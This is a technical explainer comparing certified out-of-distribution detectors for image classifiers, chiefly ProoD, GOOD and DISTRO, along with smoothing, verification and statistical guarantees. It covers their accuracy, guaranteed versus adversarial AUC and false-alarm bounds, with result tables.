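A made-up example with ten classes illustrates the tradeoff. Before the shift, the discriminator assigns q = 0.8 to a familiar image, which the classifier labels with 95% confidence. The certified upper bound on q for an unfamiliar image is 0.2.

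| Shift Δ | Confidence on the familiar image | Certified limit for the unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 85.1% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 97.6% |

At a shift of 5, the certificate no longer proves that the familiar image ranks higher. The limit assumes that the classifier is fully certain, while the familiar image's score uses the classifier's actual confidence. Large shifts push q towards 1 for both images, so the ranking then depends on this difference in confidence.

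The shift can't be learned along with the classifier. Training would make it very large, because a larger shift raises confidence on familiar images, and ProoD would then become ordinary outlier exposure. Meinke and colleagues instead trained one classifier for each whole-number shift from 0 to 6 and compared them on held-out images from the same source as the training outliers. Among the shifts with a better ordinary AUC than outlier exposure, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If none did better than outlier exposure, they chose the one with the highest ordinary AUC. This gave shifts of 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet.

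### Why confidence falls to 1/K far from the data

The discriminator is also a ReLU network, so its output grows without limit in most directions. ProoD gets its asymptotic guarantee by forcing that output to go down.

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the outputs of the discriminator's last hidden layer. They pass through ReLU, so none is negative. Meinke and colleagues allow only negative weights in the final layer, which gives

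g(x) = b − Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(x), with every wᵢ above zero

An active unit can therefore only make an input look less familiar. The proof follows an input along a ray, as in the overconfidence theorem:

1. Beyond some distance, the input αx stays in a single polytope, where each uᵢ equals αsᵢ + dᵢ for constants sᵢ and dᵢ.
2. No slope sᵢ can be negative, because uᵢ would then eventually fall below zero.
3. If at least one slope is positive, the weighted sum grows without limit. Then g tends to minus infinity and q tends to zero.
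4. No class probability can exceed 1/K + (1 − 1/K)q, which tends to 1/K. Since the K probabilities add up to 1, each of them tends to 1/K.

Step 3 requires some unit in the last hidden layer to keep growing, which is the theorem's only condition on the direction. For example, a one-dimensional discriminator with the hidden units max(0, x) and max(0, −x) could compute g = 3 − |x|. At a distance of 10 from zero, g is −7 and q is 0.09%, so with two classes the confidence is at most 50.05%, however certain the classifier is. Without the second unit, g would stay at 3 and q at 95.3% for every negative x, so the confidence could stay as high as 97.6% however far left the input moved.

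Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which this happens. They started from random points at distance 100 from the origin and used gradient ascent to maximize g, taking 20,000 steps at that distance and another 20,000 at distance 1,000. They then followed 100 of the resulting directions outward, and q fell to zero along all of them. The search is good evidence that no exceptions exist, but not a proof. Unlike CCU's theorem, theirs also doesn't give a distance beyond which confidence must be low.

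GOOD's confidence stayed low in every direction that Meinke and colleagues tested, because all the units in its last hidden layer were off. Nothing ensures that they stay off in every direction, so GOOD still has no asymptotic guarantee.

### The cost in accuracy and ordinary detection

Meinke and colleagues compared the methods using the same training outliers, photographs from OpenImages, for both CIFAR datasets. The three AUC columns are for CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and unaltered unfamiliar images:

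| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | AUC, CIFAR-100 images | AUC, house numbers | AUC, classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.01% | 77.38% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 77.25% | 91.1% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| ATOM | 93.63% | 68.32% | 78.3% | 94.4% | 79.8% |
| ACET | 93.43% | 73.02% | 86.0% | 99.3% | 89.2% |
| GOOD80 | 87.39% | below 25% | 76.7% | 90.8% | 97.4% |
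| GOOD100 | 86.96% | below 25% | 67.8% | 62.6% | 84.9% |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 77.16% | 89.8% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

On CIFAR-10, ProoD mislabelled two more of the 10,000 test images than the plain network did. On Restricted ImageNet, its accuracy was 97.25%, compared with 96.34% for the plain network and 97.10% for outlier exposure. Certification cannot explain an increase in accuracy, so the increase must come from the outliers or from chance variation in training.

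GOOD's deficit of almost eight percentage points comes mostly from using a network that IBP can handle, since a plain network with the same architecture was no more accurate than GOOD80. The reason matters little, though, to someone choosing between finished systems. CCU is not in the table, but in Meinke and Hein's tests it lost little accuracy except on CIFAR-100.

Ordinary detection gets slightly worse. With OpenImages as the training outliers, ProoD's AUC was never more than two percentage points below that of outlier exposure, and it was sometimes higher. The largest loss came with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers, when ProoD separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 80.5%, compared with 83.9% for outlier exposure. That test used a shift of only 1, which leaves the weak discriminator more influence. Meinke and colleagues repeated the training five times only for CIFAR-10,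 again with Tiny Images, and found no significant difference in ordinary performance between the two methods.

The discriminator takes up 11 megabytes, less than a third of the classifier's size, while GOOD's network takes up 135. However, it adds a lot of training time. For the CIFAR datasets, the discriminator took about 16 hours to train on one graphics card, while the classifier took 4 hours and 20 minutes. For Restricted ImageNet, the discriminator took 44 hours on one card and the classifier took 15 hours on four more powerful ones. The CIFAR discriminators made 1,000 passes through the familiar data, but Meinke and colleagues found that 100 would have given slightly weaker results. They did not train ATOM or ACET at ImageNet's resolution because both methods required too much computation.

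The phrase "(almost) for free" in the paper's title fairly describes the effect of provable robustness on accuracy and ordinary detection, but not the computation it requires.

### How strong the guarantee is

The guarantee itself varies a lot between datasets. These are ProoD's results at a radius of 0.01:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
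| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.3% | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 100.0% | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 99.9% | 38.2% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 17.3% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 91.5% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 100.0% | 22.5% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 98.9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
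| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.4% | 67.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9% | 65.7% | 66.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Smoothed noise | 98.6% | 52.7% | 53.5% |

The true worst-case AUC lies between the values in the last two columns, which are nearly equal. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it is between 53.3% and 54.1%, so a better method of calculating bounds could raise the guarantee by at most 0.8 percentage points. The low figures therefore reflect the detector's real performance under the worst attack.

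The small gap also shows that the classifier adds almost no robustness in the worst case. The certified limit is calculated as if the attack makes the classifier completely certain at the same point where q is highest. The attacks nearly reach this limit, so some altered images must come close to meeting both conditions. Outlier exposure alone had an adversarial AUC of at most 2.7% on all of these test sets.

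The results on CIFAR-100 are poor because the discriminator trained for that dataset is weak. Without any attack, it had an AUC of 56.1% on CIFAR-10 images, barely better than guessing. Its AUC on smoothed noise was 29.6%, so it usually rated the noise as more familiar than real CIFAR-100 pictures. The shift of 5 then lowered the guaranteed AUC from 26.4% for the discriminator alone to 9.0% for ProoD. An attacker can therefore make ProoD rank most pairs wrongly on CIFAR-100.

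Restricted ImageNet gives better results despite its larger images. Meinke and colleagues believe these were the first worst-case guarantees for unfamiliar images at high resolution. Flowers were the hardest of the three kinds of photographs, probably because the animal classes include insects, which people often photograph on flowers.

The guarantees weaken only gradually beyond the perturbation radius used in training. At a radius of 8/255, about three times the training radius, the guaranteed AUC was still 46.9% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers and 57.0% for distinguishing Restricted ImageNet from aircraft.

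### Is it as robust as GOOD?

In the dissertation *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers*, Meinke concludes that ProoD's combination of ideas keeps all the strengths of CCU and GOOD and none of their weaknesses. The comparison with GOOD80 on CIFAR-10 is less one-sided:

| Unfamiliar images | Guaranteed AUC, GOOD80 | Adversarial AUC, GOOD80 | Guaranteed AUC, ProoD | Adversarial AUC, ProoD |
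|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.1% | 57.1% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| House numbers | 43.4% | 76.8% | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| Classrooms | 70.6% | 93.6% | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| Smoothed noise | 72.9% | 89.9% | 38.2% | 38.8% |

GOOD80 has the better guarantee on three of the four test sets. On those three, its guaranteed AUC is higher than ProoD's adversarial AUC, so it is certainly more robust there. On house numbers, either detector could be better in the worst case. Meinke and colleagues suggest that the gaps between GOOD's guaranteed and adversarial AUCs are wide because its confidence is hard to attack, since an attack has to raise the confidence in what is essentially a random class.

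The gap on smoothed noise depends heavily on the training outliers. With 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers, ProoD's guaranteed AUC on the noise was 55.8% and GOOD80's was 57.3%. ProoD was again ahead on house numbers, at 48.8% compared with 37.5%. ProoD's main advantage over GOOD is therefore keeping its accuracy and ordinary detection rather than resisting attacks better.

For users who can accept lower accuracy, Meinke and colleagues also attached the CIFAR-10 discriminator to a classifier adversarially trained on familiar images. This classifier was 87.35% accurate, almost the same as GOOD80. Against CIFAR-100, the combination had an ordinary AUC of 82.9% and an adversarial AUC of 75.6%, both well above GOOD80's. But the classifier alone already had an adversarial AUC of 75.3%, and the combination's guaranteed AUC was only 14.3%. The certified limits hadn't changed, so this low guarantee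 must come from the robust classifier's lower confidence on familiar images. The apparent robustness in the adversarial AUCs depends on how good the attacks were.

### No useful guarantee at a fixed threshold

A detector in use needs a threshold, and here the results are much worse. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, Meinke and colleagues measured these false positive rates at 95% true positives:

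| Method | Unaltered images | Highest rate found by attack | Guaranteed upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 15.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ATOM | 33.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ACET | 3.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| GOOD80 | 26.8% | 48.8% | 100.0% |
| ProoD | 9.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | 76.9% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

The attacks got every image past ProoD's threshold, although its guaranteed AUC on the same dataset is 53.3%. Across all three familiar datasets and their main test sets, ProoD's guaranteed limit on the share of images that could pass was between 99.9% and 100%. The attacks got at least 98.7% past, so a loose bound doesn't explain the high limit.

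The two measures differ because the AUC compares each unfamiliar image with all familiar ones, including the many that get nearly full confidence. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images must be low enough for most of the ambiguous ones to pass. Suppose the threshold is 62% and there are ten classes. ProoD can guarantee a rejection only if the certified limit on confidence is below 62%, so q must stay below 57.8% throughout the ball. With a shift of 3, the discriminator's original estimate must stay below 6.4%, and few unfamiliar images meet that requirement.

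On the photographs of flowers, aircraft and cars used with Restricted ImageNet, the discriminator alone has guaranteed upper limits on its false positive rate of 63.7% to 67.8%, clearly below 100%. But it accepted more than half of these photographs even without an attack, while ProoD accepted at most 18.5%.

GOOD80 might be much safer at a threshold than its guarantee indicates, since the attacks got fewer than half of the house numbers accepted. Nobody has proved this, and a better attack might get more accepted. Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method can give useful bounds on the false positive rate under attack.

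### Later certified detectors

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) singles out GOOD and ProoD for their guarantees, in contrast to defences with only empirical robustness. DISTRO, a detector introduced in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023), keeps ProoD's discriminator and puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier. The diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it in a single step, which can also remove an attacker's changes.

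Averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and an l-infinity radius of 0.01, the two detectors compare as follows:

| Measure | ProoD | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.46% | 95.47% |
| Ordinary AUC | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Guaranteed AUC | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial AUC | 64.2% | 83.2% |

The guarantee hardly changes because it comes from the same discriminator. The higher adversarial AUC is harder to interpret because random noise makes gradients less reliable, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that this makes standard attacks much less effective. The true worst case may therefore have improved by less than 19 percentage points. DISTRO also protects familiar images against attacks, which ProoD is not designed to do. Under attacks of radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10 images, DISTRO's accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 2.7% for ProoD.

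When Franco and colleagues retrained the methods with one common architecture, DISTRO had a lower guaranteed AUC than ProoD, at 59.9% versus 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and 29.7% versus 37.7% on CIFAR-100. This comparison contains at least one error, because it lists ATOM with a guaranteed AUC of 97.6% and an adversarial AUC of 62.8%, and a valid guarantee can't exceed the AUC measured under an attack.

Their first comparison also includes a guaranteed false positive rate below 100%, an average of 72.5% over the eight datasets for an original GOOD network. Two of the datasets are pure noise, which may partly explain the lower rate, and the network was only 90.1% accurate. The result is still a partial exception to the conclusion of Meinke and colleagues, whose own table gives 100% for their retrained GOOD networks on all four main test sets, but a rate of 72.5% would be too high for most uses.

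Other recent methods offer different guarantees. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) presents a detector that provably controls its false positive rate, meaning the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake. This rate can be limited using familiar data alone, and doing so does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs get through. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) uses the distance between an input's features and those of its nearest training example. Its detection guarantee covers only adversarial examples whose alterations exceed a minimum size, whereas ProoD's guarantee covers all alterations up to a maximum size.

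*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) is closer to ProoD's aim. Its network's score can change by at most ε when the input moves by a distance of ε. Lowering every familiar score by ε and raising every unfamiliar score by ε gives an AUC that is guaranteed even if an attacker can move both kinds of input by up to ε, without needing interval bounds. Like ProoD's discriminator, the network separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones but does not assign class labels. ProoD's formula would work with any discriminator that has a certified upper bound.

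None of these methods has improved on ProoD's guaranteed AUC in a comparable test without losing accuracy. Newer defences, such as the one by Stoica and colleagues, have no certified bound to compare with ProoD's.

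## What can be guaranteed without certifiable training?

GOOD and ProoD need a network trained to keep its interval bounds tight. Other methods provide guarantees for networks that weren't trained this way. Randomised smoothing averages the network's output over noisy copies of the input. Verification after training computes tighter bounds than IBP but requires much more computation. Statistical calibration limits an error rate, without providing bounds for individual images.

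### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier F with a smoothed classifier G:

G(x) = average of F(x + noise)

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel. ROSS also uses noisy copies, but without proving a bound. A bound is possible because two nearby images have almost the same noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ much. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, state it in closed form. If G's confidence at x is p, then at every image within Euclidean distance r of x

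confidence ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula comes from the worst possible classifier. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and moving the image by r shifts the cloud by r/σ standard deviations. Among classifiers with the same average p for a class at x, the average rises most if F gives that class 100% on everything past a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, and 0% elsewhere. A share p of the original cloud then lies past the boundary, and the shift raises that share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

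Suppose G gives a teapot 20% confidence. The bound then depends on the distance and the noise:

| Distance r | Limit on confidence, σ = 0.12 | Limit on confidence, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| 0.06 | 36.6% | 23.5% |
| 0.12 | 56.3% | 27.4% |
| 0.24 | 87.7% | 35.9% |
| 0.55 | 99.99% | 60.2% |

The last row matters for comparisons with GOOD and ProoD. For CIFAR-10-sized images, a smoothing certificate needs r = 0.55 to reach the corners of an l-infinity ball with radius 0.01. With σ = 0.12, the bound at that radius is too loose to be useful. More noise tightens the bound but also obscures the image, which lowers the averaged classifier's accuracy on images like the training data.

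The bound also holds only with a certain probability, because nobody can compute the average exactly and it has to be estimated from a sample. With 10,000 noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on the error of a sample average) gives a margin of 2.1 percentage points for all ten classes together, with a failure probability of 0.001 per image. Adding this margin to a measured confidence of 17.9% gives the 20% in the example. Over 1,000 images, the expected number of failed bounds is at most one.

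The guarantee applies to G, not F, so a system has to output the averages to benefit from it. Zargarbashi and colleagues say this usually takes about 2,000 passes through the network per image. Smoothing also doesn't lower confidence by itself. If F is confident about most noisy copies of a teapot, so is G. Nor does smoothing remove the asymptotic problem, because far from the training data a ReLU network becomes nearly certain of the same class for almost all the noisy copies.

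Meinke and colleagues mention earlier work that applied smoothing to Dirichlet-based models, which output a distribution over class probabilities. Even without an attack, those models detected unfamiliar inputs clearly less well than the best methods.

### DISTRO

DISTRO, the detector by Franco and colleagues, puts a diffusion denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier. It denoises in a single step because repeated denoising destroys information about the original image and replaces it with content generated by the diffusion model. ProoD's discriminator still receives the original image, so DISTRO keeps ProoD's l-infinity certificate around unfamiliar images and its guarantee of low confidence far from the training data.

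The following accuracies on familiar CIFAR-10 images include those of a version without the discriminator:

| Measure | Plain | ProoD | Denoiser and classifier only | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.0% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Under attack, radius 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 27.1% |
| Certified label, σ = 0.12 | 28.1% | 33.9% | 82.3% | 82.8% |
| Certified label, σ = 0.25 | 14.2% | 13.5% | 64.6% | 65.6% |

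Nearly all of the gain over ProoD comes from the denoiser. The certified figures are also weaker than they look, because Franco and colleagues count a label as certified if it holds within some positive distance, however small. In effect, the figures measure how often more than half of the noisy copies get the correct label.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, DISTRO again detected unfamiliar images about as well as ProoD. The ordinary AUC was 90.9% for both, and the guaranteed l-infinity AUC was 37.5% for DISTRO and 37.7% for ProoD. DISTRO's adversarial AUC was higher, at 62.8% compared with 43.8% for ProoD, but the same doubts about attacks on a randomised classifier apply here as on CIFAR-10.

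Franco and colleagues also propose a smoothing certificate for unfamiliar images that works with any classifier. They prove that G's slope is at most √(2/π)/σ, and conclude that for p above 50%

confidence ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

at every image closer than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). For p = 60% and σ = 0.12, this limits confidence to 80.2% within a distance of 0.03, while the formula with Φ gives 69.4%. Above p = 66% the limit exceeds 100%, so it has no content.

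The more serious problem is with low confidence, which a certificate for an unfamiliar image should confirm. Franco and colleagues write that they cannot bound the score when p is 50% or less, and they give all such images a score of 0. But the limit on the slope holds for every p, so they could have computed a bound. It could not have been 0, because the confidence of a ten-class classifier is never below 10%. Using 0 instead favours the detector whenever the image is unfamiliar. They also raise the scores of familiar images to their upper bounds, although a worst-case AUC uses the original scores for those images.

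For these reasons, the guaranteed AUC reported for Euclidean distance, 89.0% for DISTRO and 52.4% for ProoD on CIFAR-10, is not a lower limit on the worst-case AUC. ATOM's score of 97.2% supports this reading. Franco and colleagues found that adding a little noise to familiar images triggers the output ATOM reserves for outliers, which left it with a certified accuracy of 0%, so its certified detection should not be nearly perfect.

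### Verification after training

IBP fails on ordinary networks partly because its bounds are loose, so a method that computes tighter bounds might certify these networks without retraining. *Verifying Probabilistic Specifications with Functional Lagrangians* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) tried such a method on networks trained with noise.

Their method is a form of Lagrangian relaxation, which treats the values inside the network as free variables and adds a penalty when they differ from the values the input would produce. The two-input network from the IBP example outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the true maximum is −0.8. The second ReLU's input is always positive, so the output simplifies to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂).

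1. Replace x₁ − x₂ inside the remaining ReLU with a free variable a between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. Add a price of ½ · [(x₁ − x₂) − a] to the output. It is zero whenever a has its correct value, so the new maximum cannot be below the true one.
3. Group the terms into [ReLU(a) − a/2] + [−x₁/2 − 3x₂/2] and maximise each bracket separately. The first is at most 0.1 and the second at most −0.8.

The sum is a bound of −0.7. With a multiplier of zero, the same steps give IBP's bound of −0.6. Any multiplier gives a valid bound, so the computer can search for the best one by gradient descent and still produce a correct certificate if it stops early.

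Berrada and colleagues generalise the penalty from a multiple of the disagreement to λ(x₁ − x₂) − λ(a), where λ can be any function. Choosing λ = ReLU makes the first bracket zero and gives the exact answer, −0.8, but the second bracket is then the original problem and no easier to solve. In larger networks, λ can be chosen to get tighter bounds at the expense of more computation.

In a separate test that certified the labels of MNIST digits at a radius of 0.1, linear Lagrange multipliers verified 72% of 100 images. Quadratic ones verified 79% but took 70% longer. An existing method verified 88% in a small fraction of the time, so the general framework was not the best tool for certifying labels.

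Certifying low confidence also requires bounding the softmax probability in the last step. One exact method is to try every combination in which each logit is at its lower bound, at its upper bound or in between. This is manageable for ten classes, which have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, but a hundred classes have far too many. Berrada and colleagues also give a looser bound that avoids this growth in combinations.

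They used linear prices and up to 1,000 unfamiliar images per test. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 units before the logits. Berrada and colleagues refer to them as both ACET and CEDA networks, but their description of the training names CEDA, which involves no search for adversarial noise. The guaranteed AUCs were as follows:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar images | Radius | Simpler bound propagation | Lagrangian method | Adversarial AUC |
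|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters | 0.01 | 65% | 79% | 91% |
| MNIST | Letters | 0.03 | 10% | 15% | 86% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 65% | 86% | 95% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1% | 8% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.004 | 30% | 40% | 75% |

These results show that a guaranteed AUC of zero under IBP can be due to the calculation rather than the network. On house numbers at radius 0.01, a network without certifiable training has a worst-case AUC of at least 86%. At radius 0.03, the guarantee falls to 8%, while the attacks still leave an AUC of 81%, so the worst-case AUC could be anywhere between the two.

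Training with IBP gives much stronger guarantees. GOOD100, which Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on house numbers, had a guaranteed AUC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 at radius 0.03. At the same radius, the Lagrangian method reached 8% against CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, ProoD guarantees 53.3% at a radius more than twice as large as the one at which Berrada and colleagues guarantee 40%. The networks and test images differ, but Meinke and colleagues also judge the IBP-trained guarantees to be significantly better. Verification took just under six minutes per problem on average, so 1,000 images would take nearly 100 hours even with only one problem per image.

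The method is more useful for networks that IBP cannot handle directly. The asymptotic theorems for Bayesian networks gave no useful certificate around a single image, but Berrada and colleagues used the method to compute such certificates for a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST. Its guaranteed AUC on letters was 68% at radius 0.01 and 37% at radius 0.05, and each calculation took about 30 seconds. They truncated the weight distribution at three standard deviations because unbounded weights would allow unbounded logits. For a network with dropout, the guaranteed AUC at radius 0.01 was 28%, worse than the 44% from simpler bound propagation.

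Berrada and colleagues also bounded the average confidence when random noise, rather than an attacker, alters an unfamiliar image. The noise could follow any distribution, as long as it stayed within a fixed range and extreme values were rare enough. This bound gave a higher guaranteed AUC than one that assumed the worst noise in the range. The guarantee is weaker, because individual noisy images may still get high confidence.

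### What a 5% false alarm guarantee promises

Statistical guarantees hold on average over inputs as well as noise. Conformal methods, the most common source of these guarantees, set a threshold on any detection score with a known error rate. Suppose an animal classifier has 999 familiar images that it was not trained on. The system raises an alarm when the classifier's confidence on a new image is below its 50th-lowest confidence on those 999.

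If the new image is also familiar and comes from the same source, all 1,000 images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new image is then among the 50 lowest with probability 50/1,000, or 5%, assuming no ties. The proof doesn't involve the network, so it holds for any architecture. Each new image requires only one pass through the network and a comparison.

The promise is that about 500 of the next 10,000 familiar images will raise a false alarm. It is an average in several ways:

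- The rate can differ between classes. If horses make up 10% of the images, the system could flag half of all horses and nothing else.
- The rate depends on which 999 images happened to be chosen. Across such sets, it has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.
- The familiar images must keep coming from the same source. A new camera can break the guarantee.

The guarantee of a 5% false alarm rate does not cover teapots, so the system could flag 95 of 100 teapots or none. A random score also satisfies the guarantee, and it would flag about five. An attacker who raises the classifier's confidence on teapots does not violate any of the guarantee's assumptions.

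Zargarbashi and colleagues combine this kind of calibration with smoothing to certify labels with less computation. On ImageNet, at a Euclidean radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images and used 1,950 passes per certificate. Their method certified 56.1% with one pass, plus 50 passes to choose the label. It guarantees that the system approves images whose labels an attack has changed at a rate of at most 5%, averaged over future images. This limit holds for every permitted attack, but not for each image, class or subgroup separately. It also requires the clean images to come from the same source as the calibration images, so it doesn't cover novel ones.

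### Guaranteeing that novel inputs are caught

A guarantee about novel inputs needs some information about them. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, get this information from an unlabelled sample that includes novel inputs, which they call aliens. In their example, a classifier identifies insects in freshwater samples, and the aliens are insects from species absent from its training data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the result holds with high probability and up to a small error.

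The method needs a clean set of familiar examples, a mixed set and the share α of aliens in the mixed set. It gives every example an anomaly score. For a threshold u, let F₀ be the share of clean examples that score at most u, and Fₘ the share of mixed examples. The share of aliens below the threshold is then

Fₐ = [Fₘ − (1 − α)F₀] / α

Suppose α is 10%, and 90% of the clean examples and 81.5% of the mixed ones fall below a threshold. Then we can calculate, without any labeled aliens, that Fₐ = (0.815 − 0.81)/0.1 = 5%, so flagging everything above the threshold catches 95% of the aliens but also flags 10% of the familiar insects.

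Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. If the mixed share were 82% instead of 81.5%, the estimate of missed aliens would double to 10%. Liu and colleagues prove that the detection rate falls short of its target by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each set has more than

½ · ln(2 / [1 − √(1 − δ)]) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

examples. With ε and δ both at 5%, this requires about 7,900 examples per set when half of the mixed set are aliens, 315,000 when a tenth are, and 35 million when one in a hundred is. In tests on artificial data with 100 to 10,000 examples, detection often fell below the 95% target when the sets were small and aliens were rare, but generally met it when both were larger.

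The guarantee holds even if the anomaly score is poor, but false alarms increase. If the score cannot distinguish aliens at all, catching 95% of them means also flagging 95% of familiar insects. If the exact share α is unknown, an upper limit is enough, provided that aliens tend to score higher than familiar insects. Using an upper limit also causes more false alarms. The strictest assumption is that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set, so the guarantee does not cover a species that arrives next year or an insect that someone has disguised.

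### Thresholds on changing data

Even the simpler guarantee about false alarms often fails in practice, because the familiar data change. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested 96 combinations of network and data, covering images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data for a false alarm rate of 10% produced an average rate of 19.4%, compared with 10.0% for thresholds set on held-out familiar test data.

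Updating a detector from its own decisions, without labels, can make it worse at detecting outliers. Some detectors store inputs that look unfamiliar and compare later inputs with them. When real outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored inputs ended up being familiar ones, and the AUC fell by an average of 16 percentage points.

Balachandran instead recalibrates the threshold on recent unlabelled inputs. The method, CDC, estimates an upper limit on the share of outliers among these inputs and makes the threshold stricter to account for that share. It kept the false alarm rate below 10% in all 1,695 tests with changed data, averaging 4.2%, but detected a median of 67% as many outliers as a threshold set using the correct labels.

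Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive, of which 50 are outliers that look exactly like the most unusual tenth of the familiar data. The 950 familiar inputs include 95 of that unusual kind, so 145 inputs look alike. Without labels, the system cannot rule out that all 145 are familiar and the data have changed. To keep false alarms within 10% even in that case, it can flag at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs, so it catches at most 100/145, or 69%, of the outliers on average. Balachandran proves that no method without labels can catch a larger share of such outliers than α/[π + α(1 − π)], where α is the false alarm limit and π is the share of inputs that are outliers. Detection can be better when outliers are easier to tell apart from familiar inputs.

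| Guarantee | What it covers | What it assumes | Cost at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP-trained bounds (GOOD, ProoD) | Every image in an l-infinity ball around one input | A network trained for tight interval bounds | About two passes through the certified network |
| Randomised smoothing | Every image within a Euclidean distance of one input, apart from a small chance of sampling error | The system outputs averages over noise | Thousands of passes |
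| DISTRO's l-infinity certificate | Every image in an l-infinity ball around one input | A discriminator trained with IBP | ProoD's cost plus one denoising step |
| Verification after training | Every image in an l-infinity ball around one input | Known weights and a small network | Seconds to minutes per bound |
| Conformal false alarm rate | Familiar inputs, on average | Future familiar inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set | One pass and a comparison |
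| PAC detection rate | Novel inputs from one distribution, on average, with high probability | A mixed sample with the same kind of novel inputs and a known limit on their share | One anomaly score and a comparison |
| Recalibration on recent inputs (CDC) | Familiar inputs after a change in the data, on average, with high probability | The estimated limit on the share of outliers remains valid | One pass, plus regular updates of the threshold |

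## Do the guarantees hold on realistic unfamiliar inputs?

GOOD and ProoD can compute a certificate for any image, including one unlike anything in their training data. The calculation uses only the network's weights, the pixel values and the radius, so the resulting limit on confidence is always valid. However, the limit may not be low, and only tests on a new kind of image can show whether it is low for such images.

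In tests so far, the guarantees have varied widely with the type of unfamiliar input. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested one digit classifier, GOOD100, on four kinds of images that were absent from its training data. Its guaranteed AUC was 100% on uniform noise, 99.4% on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, 78.0% on pictures of clothing and 3.3% on letters. Testing only on noise and photographs would have led to large overestimates for clothing and letters.

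Similarity to the training outliers doesn't reliably predict the result either. Meinke and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 version of ProoD with OpenImages photographs as outliers. Its guaranteed AUC was 47.7% on other OpenImages photographs but 82.2% on cropped pictures of scenes from LSUN. The limits are proved for the tested images, but the AUC is only an estimate for other images from the same source. The classroom test set has 300 images, so the standard error could be up to about three percentage points.

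### How far a ball reaches

For CIFAR-10, every point in an l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 around an image is within a Euclidean distance of 0.55 from that image. The largest possible distance between two valid images, such as all-black and all-white, is 55.4, which is a hundred times as far. Two independent images of uniform noise are typically about 22.6 apart.

Even the 0.55 is reached only if every pixel changes by the full 0.01. Changing a single pixel by 0.02 moves the image by only 0.02 in Euclidean distance, but that is enough to leave the ball. Ordinary changes to a scene go much further:

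| Change | Pixel value before | Pixel value after | Change as a multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture brighter by 3 of 255 levels | 0.500 | 0.512 | 1.2 |
| Fog that mixes in 20% white | 0.50 | 0.60 | 10 |
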